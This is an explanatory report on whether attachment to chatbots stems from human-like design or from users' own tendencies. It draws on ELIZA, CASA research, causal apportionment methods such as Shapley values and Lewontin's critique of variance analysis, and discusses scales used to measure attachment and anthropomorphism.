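# Attachment to chatbots: how much comes from human-like design and how much from the user

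## Two sources of attachment to a chatbot

Some people become attached to chatbots, which are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. They feel close to a chatbot, seek it out, and grieve or grow anxious when they lose it. Developers contribute to this attachment by giving chatbots names, voices, a memory of past conversations and lines such as "I missed you". Users also contribute, because people readily see nonhuman things as persons. How much each contributes has been unclear since the first chatbot.

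### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the program ELIZA in 1966 and named it after Eliza in *Pygmalion*, who learns to speak like a lady. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, and the program typed a reply. Weizenbaum (1966) described a simple mechanism. The program scanned the sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence according to a template attached to that keyword, and rejoined the pieces with stock words. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", copy whatever verb stood between them, and print "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a remark that fits almost anything or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

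The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method, which consists mostly of repeating the patient's own words. Weizenbaum picked this role because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. The patient then credits the therapist with knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum wrote that all of this is "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

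A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told a story about the program that people still repeat. His secretary had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and asked him to leave the room. Other users confessed personal problems to it, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, they still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained that the program understood nothing.

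ELIZA had some human-like features, so users' attachment to it does not show that attachment comes entirely from the user. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the program calls itself "I" and, after the user mentions being depressed, prints that it is sorry to hear it. A developer who wanted to make a chatbot less human-like today would probably start by removing the first-person pronoun and the expressions of sympathy.

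The instructions mattered as well. Weizenbaum told newcomers to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. When they did step out, the replies quickly got worse. So some of the illusion came from what users were told beforehand, rather than from the program's features or the user's character. A request for privacy after a few typed sentences shows a willingness to confide, but not a lasting bond. Weizenbaum thought that users would not defend the illusion "against all odds" and that their picture of the program could collapse if they had to make too many excuses for it.

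Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret a machine, rather than a chatbot for its own sake. His 1966 paper sketches experiments that would have given better evidence. Researchers could make the program worse in controlled steps and see at what point people stop finding it credible, or they could vary what people are told at the start, including whether they are dealing with a machine. Weizenbaum never ran these experiments.

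### Human-likeness in the product and in the user's mind

The word "anthropomorphic" can describe a chatbot that talks like a person or one that people take for a person. To distinguish the role of design from that of the user, this report uses two terms. *Designed human-likeness* means the human-like features a developer gives a system, which anyone can list without asking a user. *Anthropomorphism* means a user's attribution of human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human.

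The philosopher Henry Shevlin has proposed the word "anthropomimesis" for human-like design. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) apply the term to robots, attributing anthropomimesis to the designer and anthropomorphism to the perceiver. They cite a review of 57 robot studies that found seven different definitions of anthropomorphism, though most commonly the studies gave none. They class ELIZA as "weak" anthropomimesis because it is human-like only on the surface, and ChatGPT as "robust" because its conversation resembles human thought and behaviour much more closely.

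Researchers disagree about whether a feature must be intentional to count as design. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, define human-likeness by what designers intend to mimic. Axelsson and Shevlin also count features that designers put in without noticing. The wider definition works better for chatbots. Language models learn from human writing, and, as *AI Automatons* (2025) points out, human-sounding language can make a system seem human even when nobody intended it to. Even if no employee decided that the program should write "I feel sad", the sentence is still a feature of the product, and the developer is best placed to remove it.

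Phillips and de Visser distinguish four outcomes, depending on whether a robot has a human-like design and whether people attribute human qualities to it. When people attribute feelings and intentions to a robot without a human-like design, Phillips and de Visser call it "emergent anthropomorphism". This outcome is the closest to what this report calls *projection*, the part of anthropomorphism that comes from the user's own dispositions, needs and beliefs, whatever the design. But projection also occurs with human-like designs. Someone who would have seen a friend in a much plainer program may also see one in a chatbot with a name and a warm voice, and an observer who sees only the second case cannot tell what the name and voice added. Nearly all popular chatbots have human-like designs.

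Phillips and de Visser also argue that design features often affect people through anthropomorphism, so the two shouldn't be treated as rival explanations. This seems right, and it means that the contrast worth testing is between design and projection, since both can work through anthropomorphism. In their example, a robot with eyes backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker concludes that it is frightened and another that it is being polite. Both see the same eyes and movement, so the difference has to come from the onlookers.

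### When people see a person

The most widely used account of what users bring is the three-factor theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*. Anthropomorphism is common but varies widely, and the theory attributes this variation to one kind of knowledge and two motives.

This knowledge is what everyone knows about people. We know from the inside what it is like to be a person, and from experience how others behave, so we draw on this knowledge most readily when we guess how something unfamiliar works. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo predict that people anthropomorphize more when such knowledge comes easily to mind and seems to apply. Fluent conversation presumably makes it seem much more applicable, since until recently only people could converse fluently.

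One motive, called effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict what is going on around us. Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a way of guessing what it will do next, so users have a reason to think of a program in human terms when its replies are hard to predict. The other, sociality motivation, is the wish for company. People who lack connection with others should be more inclined to see human qualities in things that aren't human.

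The theory doesn't divide neatly into a designer's share and a user's share. Loneliness comes from the user, although a product could make it worse. Knowledge about people also comes from the user, but a cue such as a voice or a first name may prompt the user to apply it. If a lonely user responds to a warm phrase that a contented user would ignore, no fixed portion of the response is due to the phrase.

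The theory is also about anthropomorphism, which is different from attachment. A chess player may think a program is cunning without feeling fond of it, and people grow attached to old cars without believing that the cars feel anything for them. Seeing a chatbot as humanlike probably makes attachment more likely, but evidence about anthropomorphism is not necessarily evidence about attachment.

### Computers as social actors

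Another line of research suggested that people need hardly any encouragement to treat a machine socially. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves ran a series of experiments with ordinary computers and concluded that people apply social rules to them without thinking. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises the main results. People returned a computer's politeness, judged it by gender stereotypes when it had gendered cues, and favoured it when the experimenters had put it on their team. They did so even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment. This finding is known as "computers are social actors" (CASA).

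CASA seems to support the user's side, because a 1990s desktop computer had little that was human about it, but the evidence has two limits. The experimenters supplied the gender cue and the team membership, so participants were still responding to something, however slight. The studies also typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, and a person can be polite to a machine for half an hour without forming a bond with it.

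The result may also no longer hold. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports a failed replication. Desktop computers have hardly become less human-like since the 1990s, so the most likely explanation is that the users changed. Phillips and de Visser expect something similar with robots, because novelty and ignorance encourage people to project more onto them and familiarity can reduce this. If so, projection depends on what people are used to, and researchers can't measure it once and subtract it from every later result.

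None of this shows that people have stopped responding socially to chatbots, which talk back in a way that desktop computers never did. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss a claim by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression of a speaking agent fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with current language models. Freire and colleagues rightly object that a lasting impression need not be correct, but that matters little for attachment. A bond needs time to form, so a design that sustains the impression for months may contribute a good deal, even if the impression first came from the user.

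### Who is responsible

There are two simple positions, and each has serious people behind it.

On one view, attachment to chatbots comes from how developers design them. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, writes that deliberate design decisions, rather than users' confusion, largely drive the growing habit of attributing minds to chatbots. He argues that the model behind ChatGPT, released in 2022, was no great advance in raw ability, but the company had tuned it for conversation and opened it to everyone. Because the two changes came together, we cannot tell from this episode how much the tuning did by itself. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems, likewise attribute new risks to human-like design features, including that users form emotional connections and come to rely on the system too much. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues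 (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*, note that companies may have an incentive to add human-like features to keep people engaged, while the harm falls on users and institutions.

The other view is that the attachment comes from the user. Madeline Reinecke argues on an Oxford ethics blog that, because of basic facts about human psychology, seeing a mind in a chatbot is bound to be common and may even be irresistible. Freire and colleagues take the reactions to ELIZA as evidence that people can see a mind in a system because of their own dispositions rather than anything the system can do. Differences between users also support this view. Fabes and colleagues observe that some people fall in love with chatbots and mourn them when they change, while others only use them as tools.

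The case of Blake Lemoine can be used to support both explanations of attachment, the chatbot's design and the user's own psychology. Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job included testing a language model called LaMDA for discriminatory speech, and in 2022 he announced that it was conscious. Reinecke takes his story as a lesson about human minds, since if it could happen to him, it could happen to many users. Shevlin points to the transcripts, in which the model's output included statements that it was aware of its existence and felt "happy or sad at times". Nobody gave Lemoine a version of LaMDA that didn't produce such statements, so nobody knows whether he would still have come to believe it was conscious.

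Reinecke's claim is about causes and does not by itself settle who is to blame. Axelsson and Shevlin would hold users responsible to the extent that the impression arose from their own idiosyncratic perceptions, and designers squarely responsible where it followed from aggressively human-like design. But they add that when users are children or people with cognitive impairments, the developer may be responsible even if the design is restrained and the impression comes mostly from the user's vulnerability. This reasoning could extend to other users. If the tendency to see a person in a chatbot really is close to irresistible, every developer can foresee it, which weakens the excuse that it came from the user. That excuse is much better when the reaction was rare and nobody could have expected it.

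The answer matters to courts, regulators and designers. In lawsuits over chatbots, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective must show that the design affected what happened to the user. Banning chatbots from claiming to have feelings will achieve little if lonely users become just as attached without the claim, and warning labels will achieve little if the design makes users attached despite the warning. Designers face a similar choice between changing the product and changing what users believe about it.

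## What an experiment can separate, and what it cannot

A designer considering whether to remove a chatbot's expressions of feeling needs to know how attached the same users would become without them. Nobody can observe this for a single person, because someone who has spent a month with the warm version can't go back and spend the same month with a plain one. Researchers instead assign people to the two versions at random. The groups are then alike on average in loneliness, age and everything else, apart from chance differences, which researchers can allow for. Any remaining difference in attachment comes from the difference between the versions.

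An experiment estimates how much attachment differs between two chatbot designs for the same kind of user. People who argue about responsibility usually want to know what share of the attachment is due to the company and what share to the user. When two causes interact, researchers can know every such difference exactly and still have no way to calculate those shares.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers build two versions of a chatbot. The human-like version has a name, calls itself "I" and tells users that it missed them. The machine-like version does none of this. The researchers first use a questionnaire to sort people by their disposition to see a person in a machine, and then give half of each group each version. After a month they measure attachment on a scale from 0 to 100. The average scores, which are invented, look like this:

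| | Machine-like design | Human-like design | Added by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low disposition | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| High disposition | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Added by disposition | 10 | 30 | |

A *factorial* experiment tests every combination of the levels of two or more factors, which lets researchers estimate main effects and interaction effects. With two factors, the *main effect* of one is its effect averaged over the levels of the other. The *interaction effect* is how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Here, design adds 5 points in one disposition group and 25 in the other. With equal numbers of low- and high-disposition users, the main effect of design is the average, 15 points, and the interaction is the difference, 20 points.

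Attachment rises by 35 points from the lowest score to the highest. Design alone adds 5 points and disposition alone adds 10. The other 20 arise only when a user with a high disposition uses a human-like chatbot.

The main effect of the design depends on who takes part. The human-like design would add 7 points on average if one user in ten had a high disposition, and 23 if nine in ten did. Two careful experiments could therefore report very different effects of the same design if one recruited students and the other recruited from a forum for companion apps.

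The interaction depends on the scale of measurement. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that an effect can differ between groups when measured as a difference but not when measured as a ratio, or the other way round. If the highest score in the example were 30 instead of 45, the human-like design would add 5 points in one group and 10 in the other, but it would multiply the score by 1.5 in both. Attachment questionnaires add another problem, since nobody knows whether going from 10 to 15 is as big a change as going from 40 to 45. If we replace the four scores with their ranks, 1 to 4, the interaction disappears. It may be better to count the people who meet some criterion, such as distress at losing the chatbot, because counts of people can be meaningfully added and questionnaire points may not be.

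The researchers assigned the designs but only measured disposition. *On the distinction between interaction and effect modification* (2009) defines interaction by the effects of two interventions, and effect modification by how the effect of one intervention varies between groups. By these definitions, the example shows effect modification. High-disposition users may also be lonelier or spend more time online. The experiment shows that the human-like design adds 25 points for these users, but not that the effect would fall to 5 if they stopped seeing persons in machines. The 10 points that disposition seems to add on its own could also come from something else. The rest of the example assumes that disposition does cause these differences, because that is the most favorable case for dividing attachment into shares.

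### Dividing the joint effect

Dividing the 35 points between design and disposition requires a rule for splitting the 20 that neither factor produces alone. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for cooperative games. To calculate it, one adds the factors one at a time, records how much each contributes, and averages the contributions over every possible order. If design comes first, it adds 5 and disposition then adds 30. If disposition comes first, it adds 10 and design then adds 25. The averages are 15 for design and 20 for disposition, so each factor gets what it adds alone plus half of the joint 20.

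*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) recommends this method to courts that must divide a loss among several wrongdoers. The paper starts from two limits. Each wrongdoer should pay at least the damage they would have caused alone and at most the damage their involvement added. In the chatbot example, these limits allow design any share from 5 to 25 points, with the rest going to disposition. The experiment determines the limits but not where design's share falls between them.

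Picking a point requires further principles. Ferey and Dehez use a proof that only the Shapley value meets three requirements: the shares add up to the total, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and a cause's share never falls unless its contributions do. These requirements are reasonable, but they are about fairness. Ferey and Dehez also allow a judge to drop equal treatment and weight the parties differently to reflect negligence or misconduct. Design would then get 5 points plus whatever fraction of the 20 the judge thought right. A judge might give a larger fraction to a company that had advertised to lonely people, and no attachment score could show this was a mistake. Equal treatment is also less natural here than between two careless drivers, because one of the "parties" is a trait of the person who was harmed.

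In this example the Shapley shares happen to equal the main effects, which makes them look more like measurements than they are. The main effect of 15 means that replacing the human-like design would cut average attachment by 15 points in a population with equal numbers of both kinds of user. The Shapley share of 15 is the part of a high-disposition user's score credited to the design, and it can't be used to predict how that score would change. Replacing the design for that user would lower the score by 25 points.

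Someone with a different purpose could reasonably count the joint part twice. In *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009) ask what each party should pay to give everyone the right incentive to be careful. Under their rule, when two careless acts reinforce each other, each party pays for the whole increase in risk that its act produced, given what the other party did. The payments then add up to more than the harm. By the same rule, 25 of the 35 points would be attributed to design and 30 to disposition. The total is 55 because the joint 20 points count towards both factors, since a change in either would have prevented them.

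### Causes that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists met the same problem when they tried to say how much disease each risk factor causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and calls each condition in the set a *component cause*. It gives the example of a light switch, which people call the cause of the light because it is usually the last thing to change, although the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. People may judge chatbots in the same way, seeing a voice as the cause when users become attached after a company adds it, and a divorce as the cause when a newly divorced user becomes attached to a chatbot that hasn't changed.

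In Rothman and Greenland's example, people who neither smoke nor drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 1 case per 100,000 person-years. The rate is 4 for people who only smoke, 3 for people who only drink, and 12 for people who do both. If these differences are all causal, then without smoking the rate among people who do both would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without drinking it would fall from 12 to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. These *attributable fractions* add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes. Rothman and Greenland conclude that such a sum has no upper limit.

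They also describe an argument that goes wrong by ignoring this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The 40% figure may well have been too high, but subtraction can't show that, because a single cancer can have several of these causes. It would be just as wrong to argue that if loneliness accounts for 70% of cases of attachment, design can account for at most 30%.

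Attachment to a chatbot requires both a chatbot and a human tendency to bond with things that talk, so it is true both that every case depends on the product and that every case depends on the user. Rothman and Greenland similarly argue that every disease is 100% environmental and 100% inherited. Such statements are correct but useless to a designer, who needs to know what would change if a particular feature were different.

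Even a perfect experiment on a population doesn't show how the causes combined in any one person. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) shows this with two people and two exposures, which could be a chatbot's voice and its memory. Suppose Ann becomes attached if the chatbot has either feature, and Ben only if it has both. With voice alone or memory alone, one of the two becomes attached, and with both features, both do. The effects of voice and memory seem to add up, although Ben needed both features to become attached. The averages would be the same if Ann responded only to the voice and Ben only to the memory. An experiment that finds no interaction on average therefore doesn't prove that the features work independently in each user.

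### Why "variance explained" misleads

Surveys of users often report the percentage of the variation in attachment that a trait such as loneliness statistically explains. Readers can easily mistake this for the percentage that loneliness causes.

In the four-group example, if half of all users have a high disposition and everyone scores their group's average, then when everybody uses the human-like chatbot, half score 15 and half score 45. Disposition explains all of this variation, because everyone has the same design. But if the company switched everyone to the machine-like version, the scores would be 10 and 20, and the mean would fall from 30 to 15. In that sense, design is responsible for half of the average score even though it explains none of the variation.

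The percentages also change with the popularity of each design, even though the chatbots and the users stay the same:

| Users with the human-like design | Variation explained by design | By disposition | By interaction | Average fall if these users lose the human-like design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 55% | 14% | 15 points |
| 90% | 9% | 87% | 4% | 15 points |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15 points |

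The 50% row shows the percentages a balanced experiment would produce. They are no more fundamental than those in the other rows, because they depend on the researchers' decision to split people evenly. The interaction looks minor in that row, at 14%, but it accounts for 20 of the 35 points between the most and least attached groups.

The classic criticism of this kind of analysis comes from the decades-long debate in genetics about nature and nurture. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one only prepares the mortar, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is no sensible way to work out who contributed more. Geneticists couldn't say how much of a person's height came from genes, so they asked instead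 how much of the *differences* in height within a population went with differences in genes. Lewontin objects that they had replaced what they wanted to study almost without noticing.

He calls the result a "local analysis" because it depends on which genes and environments are common in one population at one time. The variation that seems to come from the environment depends on the mix of genes, and vice versa. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total, as it does in the chatbot example. When half of the users have each design, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 181. It rises to 225 when everyone has the human-like design, even though design no longer varies, because users differ most in how they respond to that design.

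Lewontin warned that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still change completely when the environment does. Rothman and Greenland give the example of phenylketonuria, which many people consider purely genetic even though a suitable diet can prevent the intellectual disability it may cause. Similarly, even if a survey found that users' traits explain nearly all the variation in attachment to today's chatbots, a redesign might still sharply reduce attachment.

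Instead, Lewontin wanted the *norm of reaction*, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four scores at the start of the example are a very small norm of reaction for attachment. He allows one exception to his criticism, when the effects simply add up, so that a design adds the same number of points for every user. Researchers can then apply that number to other populations, but design would still explain none of the variation among people who all had the same chatbot. He also warns that finding little interaction doesn't justify assuming that effects add up, because a study that covers a narrow range of conditions tends to underestimate interaction. This applies to any study of attachment in which all the chatbots are rather similar.

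More than thirty years later, Northcott noted that biologists still often used the analysis of variance to measure the relative strength of causes, and argued that it is ill-suited to this. Lewontin went further and thought that the simple division of variance into genetic and environmental parts had no use at all. That seems too strong for chatbots. A company can use the variation among its present users to learn which of them are most likely to be distressed by a change to its chatbot, though not how much distress its design causes.

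### No chatbot is free of design

Somebody had to decide how the "machine-like" version in the example would talk, so it was designed too, although the label suggests otherwise. A program that never uses "I" must call itself "this system" or leave out the subject, and users may find the result cold. Some may even find it rude, which is a human quality too. Even ELIZA, which looks bare today, had human-like features.

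Every control condition is therefore another design, and the measured effect depends on which one researchers choose. Suppose a third version keeps reminding users that it has no feelings, and high-disposition users score 12 with it. The human-like design then adds 33 points compared with this version and 25 compared with the machine-like one, and both figures are correct. Researchers could just as accurately say that the machine-like design prevents 25 points of attachment. Pearce and Greenland observe that whether a factor causes or prevents an outcome often depends only on how researchers label the categories, and that in such cases "there is no 'correct' reference group".

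Nobody can observe how users would respond to a chatbot with no design, which limits what experiments can reveal about projection, the user's own contribution. The 10 points that disposition adds "alone" are the extra attachment of high-disposition users to one particular plain chatbot, and another plain chatbot could produce a different number. Researchers could, however, test several plain versions and see how much of the difference between users persists in all of them.

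Removing one human-like cue can also change the chatbot in other ways. A chatbot without memory seems less like a friend, but it is also less useful, because users have to repeat themselves. If they become less attached to it, the lost convenience may be the reason. An ablation study, which removes one component and holds the rest fixed, therefore needs a control that lacks the cue but works equally well. For memory, this might be a chatbot that remembers the user's dietary restrictions but never brings up an earlier conversation as a shared experience.

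The best control depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A developer should compare its chatbot with a version it could release instead, and a regulator should use the version a proposed rule would require. A very stilted chatbot that no company would sell may help a psychologist isolate the effect of a cue, but it makes the effect of ordinary human-like design look larger than a realistic control would.

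### Users change the chatbot

A drug trial can give everyone in a group the same pill, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes. Fabes and colleagues argue that after hundreds of exchanges, two people in the same experimental condition may no longer be using equivalent chatbots. A chatbot with memory can adapt to a user's ratings and settings, the topics they avoid, and the answers they ask it to redo. Users also learn which phrasings work, and the exchanges become routine. Fabes and colleagues offer this as a framework and don't measure how much the chatbots' behavior diverges, which researchers could check by comparing transcripts.

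Random assignment still works when users and chatbots influence each other. If researchers randomly give one group a human-like chatbot and another group a machine-like one, the difference in attachment shows the effect of being given one rather than the other, including the effects of how users and chatbots then respond to each other. This is the effect a company needs to know when deciding which chatbot to release.

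It is much harder to say what produced the effect when the chatbot adapts to the user. Suppose a lonely user writes a lot about her feelings, the chatbot answers more warmly as a result, and she becomes attached. The warmth would not have appeared if she had asked only about spreadsheets, or if the developer had built the chatbot to stay formal whatever people write. The warmth therefore belongs to the joint part of the effect, like the 20 points in the example.

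Comparing only conversations that turned out equally warm would not solve this problem. Users helped to make them warm, so selecting on warmth would undo the random assignment, and the groups would no longer contain similar people. Perhaps only the most confiding users drew out a warm conversation in the machine-like condition, while nearly everyone did in the human-like condition.

It would be safer to break the loop in the experiment itself, by writing the chatbot's replies in advance or fixing how warm it may be. Both methods make the experiment less realistic, since a chatbot's responsiveness may be a large part of what people become attached to. A very short experiment also limits the loop, but Fabes and colleagues point out that a ten-minute conversation reveals little about how a relationship develops. In a long trial, the company that supplies the model may update it partway through,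 which would alter the condition without the researchers or participants being told.

### What each kind of study can identify

Each method in the table holds something fixed in order to learn about something else.

| Kind of study | What differs between the people compared | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, with one cue switched on or off at random | The cue | The immediate effect of that cue on those users, against the chosen control | Whether a bond would form, and whether the cue would work the same way alongside other cues |
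| Same chatbot, with different information given at random | What users believe about the chatbot | How far a change in belief alters the response to that chatbot | The effect of design, and any disposition that information doesn't alter |
| Trial lasting weeks, with designs assigned at random | The design, and whatever users and chatbot then make of it | The effect of being given one design instead of another | Which cue was responsible, if the designs differ in several |
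| Any of these experiments, with users' dispositions measured beforehand | The design or information, within each kind of user | Which users respond more strongly | Whether changing a user's disposition would change the response |
| Survey of people who use existing products | Users' traits, and the products they chose | Which traits go with stronger attachment in the present market | What design contributes, and whether the trait came before the attachment |
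| Observation of a real product before and after a change | The product, at a time the company chose | How existing users react when a familiar chatbot changes | What else changed at the same time, and how new users would respond to each version |

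## How attachment and anthropomorphism are measured

Researchers mostly measure attachment by asking people how much they agree with statements about a chatbot, and sometimes by observing what people do. The statements range from feeling mildly sad when a week of conversations ends to being unable to bear losing access, so "attachment" can refer to rather different things in different studies.

### Questionnaires about the bond

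In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They measured emotional dependence with five statements, such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot", which participants rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). They adapted the statements from the "craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale, which is about dependence on other people, by replacing the person with a chatbot. They also used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose eleven statements cover compulsive use and its consequences, such as lost sleep, procrastination and failed attempts to cut down.

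A scale validated for dependence on a partner may not work for dependence on a chatbot. In this trial, few people agreed with the statements. After a week of use, the average was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Scores this low leave little room to detect whether a design reduces dependence. The same average could also come from a few strongly dependent users or from many who agreed slightly with one statement. Scores from the first week did strongly predict those from the last, so they weren't just noise.

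The timing of the first measurement also matters. Nobody can depend on a chatbot they haven't used yet, so Fang and colleagues measured starting scores after the first week and adjusted for them when comparing designs at the end. If a design makes people dependent within days, this adjustment removes part of that effect from the comparison.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, started from users rather than from a scale about human relationships. They interviewed 52 people who were already emotionally involved with a chatbot, 35 of whom described the relationship as romantic, and turned the interviews into 51 statements. After an expert review and a survey of 673 Chinese users, with an average age of 23, they kept 20. The resulting Human-AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) has four parts of five statements each:

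| Part of the HAABI | What it covers | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | Feeling that the relationship is real and mutual | 0.82 |
| Separation anxiety | Distress at losing the chatbot or being forgotten by it | 0.80 |
| Emotional investment | Confiding in the chatbot and comforting it | 0.76 |
| Romantic intimacy | Romantic feelings, sexual conversations, declarations of love | 0.77 |

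Chen and colleagues checked this structure in the 474 users who saw their chatbot as a confidant, friend, partner or relative. They found the four parts in a random half of this group and confirmed them in the other half. People who called their chatbot a tool or an assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5 on the whole inventory, compared with 4.17 for people who called it a friend, partner or relative. This comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because someone who has just called a chatbot their partner is unlikely to deny having shared intimate moments with it.

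Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, shows how consistently people answer the items of a scale. For the whole HAABI it is 0.905, which is high, but alpha also rises with the number of items. If *k* items vary equally and correlate with one another at *r* on average, alpha equals *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Twenty items reach 0.905 with an average correlation of only 0.32, and four items with the same average correlation would reach 0.66. Alpha also doesn't show what the items measure, since twenty statements about loving football would probably have a high alpha too.

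Other scales adapt the theory of adult attachment. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) explains that psychologists commonly measure two things in adults: anxiety about rejection, and avoidance of intimacy. The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which Yang and Oshio published in 2025, applies both to chatbots. A typical anxiety statement is "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me", and a typical avoidance statement is "I prefer to keep distance from the AI". Among Chen and colleagues' 474 users, alpha was 0.885 for the four anxiety statements and 0.736 for the three avoidance statements. (They describe the answers as running from 1 to 5 but report an average of 5.37 for anxiety, so one of these must be a mistake.)

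The anxiety and avoidance scores describe a style of attachment more than its strength. In attachment theory, people low on both are securely attached, so a user with a strong, untroubled bond could get a low anxiety score. HAABI scores correlate with anxiety at 0.54 and with avoidance at −0.38, which suggests that HAABI measures something related to these two scores but different from them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used milder statements in another four-week trial, this time with about 2,000 British adults. Their main measure of attachment was separation distress. Each week, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100. Ordinary users can agree with this even if their chatbot use isn't causing them problems,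 so scores can vary more. But random error affects a single statement more than a long scale, and alpha can't be calculated for it.

Kirk and colleagues added statements about feeling understood, feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and relying on the chatbot. Reliance included having used its information or acted on its advice that week, which people can do without being attached to it, for example by cooking a recipe it suggested. They also showed participants seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair best represented their closeness to the chatbot.

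### Anthropomorphism before and after use

Researchers can measure anthropomorphism as a trait, which is a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize, or as a state, which is how humanlike the person considers a particular chatbot after using it. To study projection, they need to measure the trait before participants use the chatbot, because using it could influence their answers.

The best-known measure of the tendency to anthropomorphize is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published in 2010. People rate from 0 to 10 how far fifteen animals, machines and natural things, such as fish, cars and mountains, have intentions, emotions, consciousness, free will or a mind of their own. The items about technology seem the most relevant to chatbots, because someone who thinks that animals have emotions is probably right and may have no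 inclination to see a chatbot as a person. But the technology items are about cars, television sets, computers and robots, none of which could hold a fluent conversation in 2010.

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues used a measure more specific to chatbots. Participants described their ideal AI assistant on scales such as cold to warm and robot to human, and said whether they found it acceptable for AI to express emotions. The researchers then sorted them into "Enthusiasts" (56%) and "Sceptics" (44%). This shows who wants a human-like chatbot, but not who will see a mind in one, since a person may want a program to be warm just because that makes it more pleasant to use.

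Researchers usually measure how much people anthropomorphise a particular chatbot by having them rate it after use. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants said after four weeks whether the chatbot seemed to recognise their negative emotions and share their feelings. Because the questions came at the end, a link between the answers and dependence could mean that seeing feelings in the chatbot made people dependent, or that dependent people came to see feelings in it.

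Measured anthropomorphism also depends on the exact question. Kirk and colleagues asked how conscious AI assistants *seem* in conversation, and separately whether they actually are conscious, feel emotions or feel pain. Answers to the first question correlated with answers to the others at only about 0.3. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, 21 of the 52 people described the chatbot as having an independent consciousness, though in many of those discussions they also acknowledged that it is a program. A user who holds both views might score high or low on anthropomorphism depending on which one the researcher asks about. Both of Kirk and colleagues' questions were also about AI assistants in general, so a participant might have had several products in mind.

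Researchers can also mistake users' ratings for a measure of the design. Before the main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate versions of the chatbot on scales that included "robot-like to human-like", to check that the versions differed as intended. Such ratings are useful for this check, but they are still users' judgements, so researchers who sorted chatbots by them would count part of the users' anthropomorphism as design. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by setting the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour numerically inside the model, so they could describe each version without using ratings.

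### When a scale contains its own explanation

The HAABI inventory counts people as more bonded to a chatbot if they agree with statements such as "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me" and "The emotional connection between me and the AI is mutual". Anyone who agrees with these has already attributed feelings to the chatbot. A survey that uses the HAABI could therefore find that people who attribute feelings to a chatbot are more attached to it, even if anthropomorphism doesn't lead to attachment.

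If the four parts of the HAABI varied equally and were uncorrelated, emotional realism would still correlate with the total score at 0.5, because it makes up a quarter of that total. The actual correlation is 0.83. Comparing emotional realism with separation anxiety alone is fairer, and gives 0.55. So the relationship isn't just an artefact of adding the parts together, although some of the 0.55 may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

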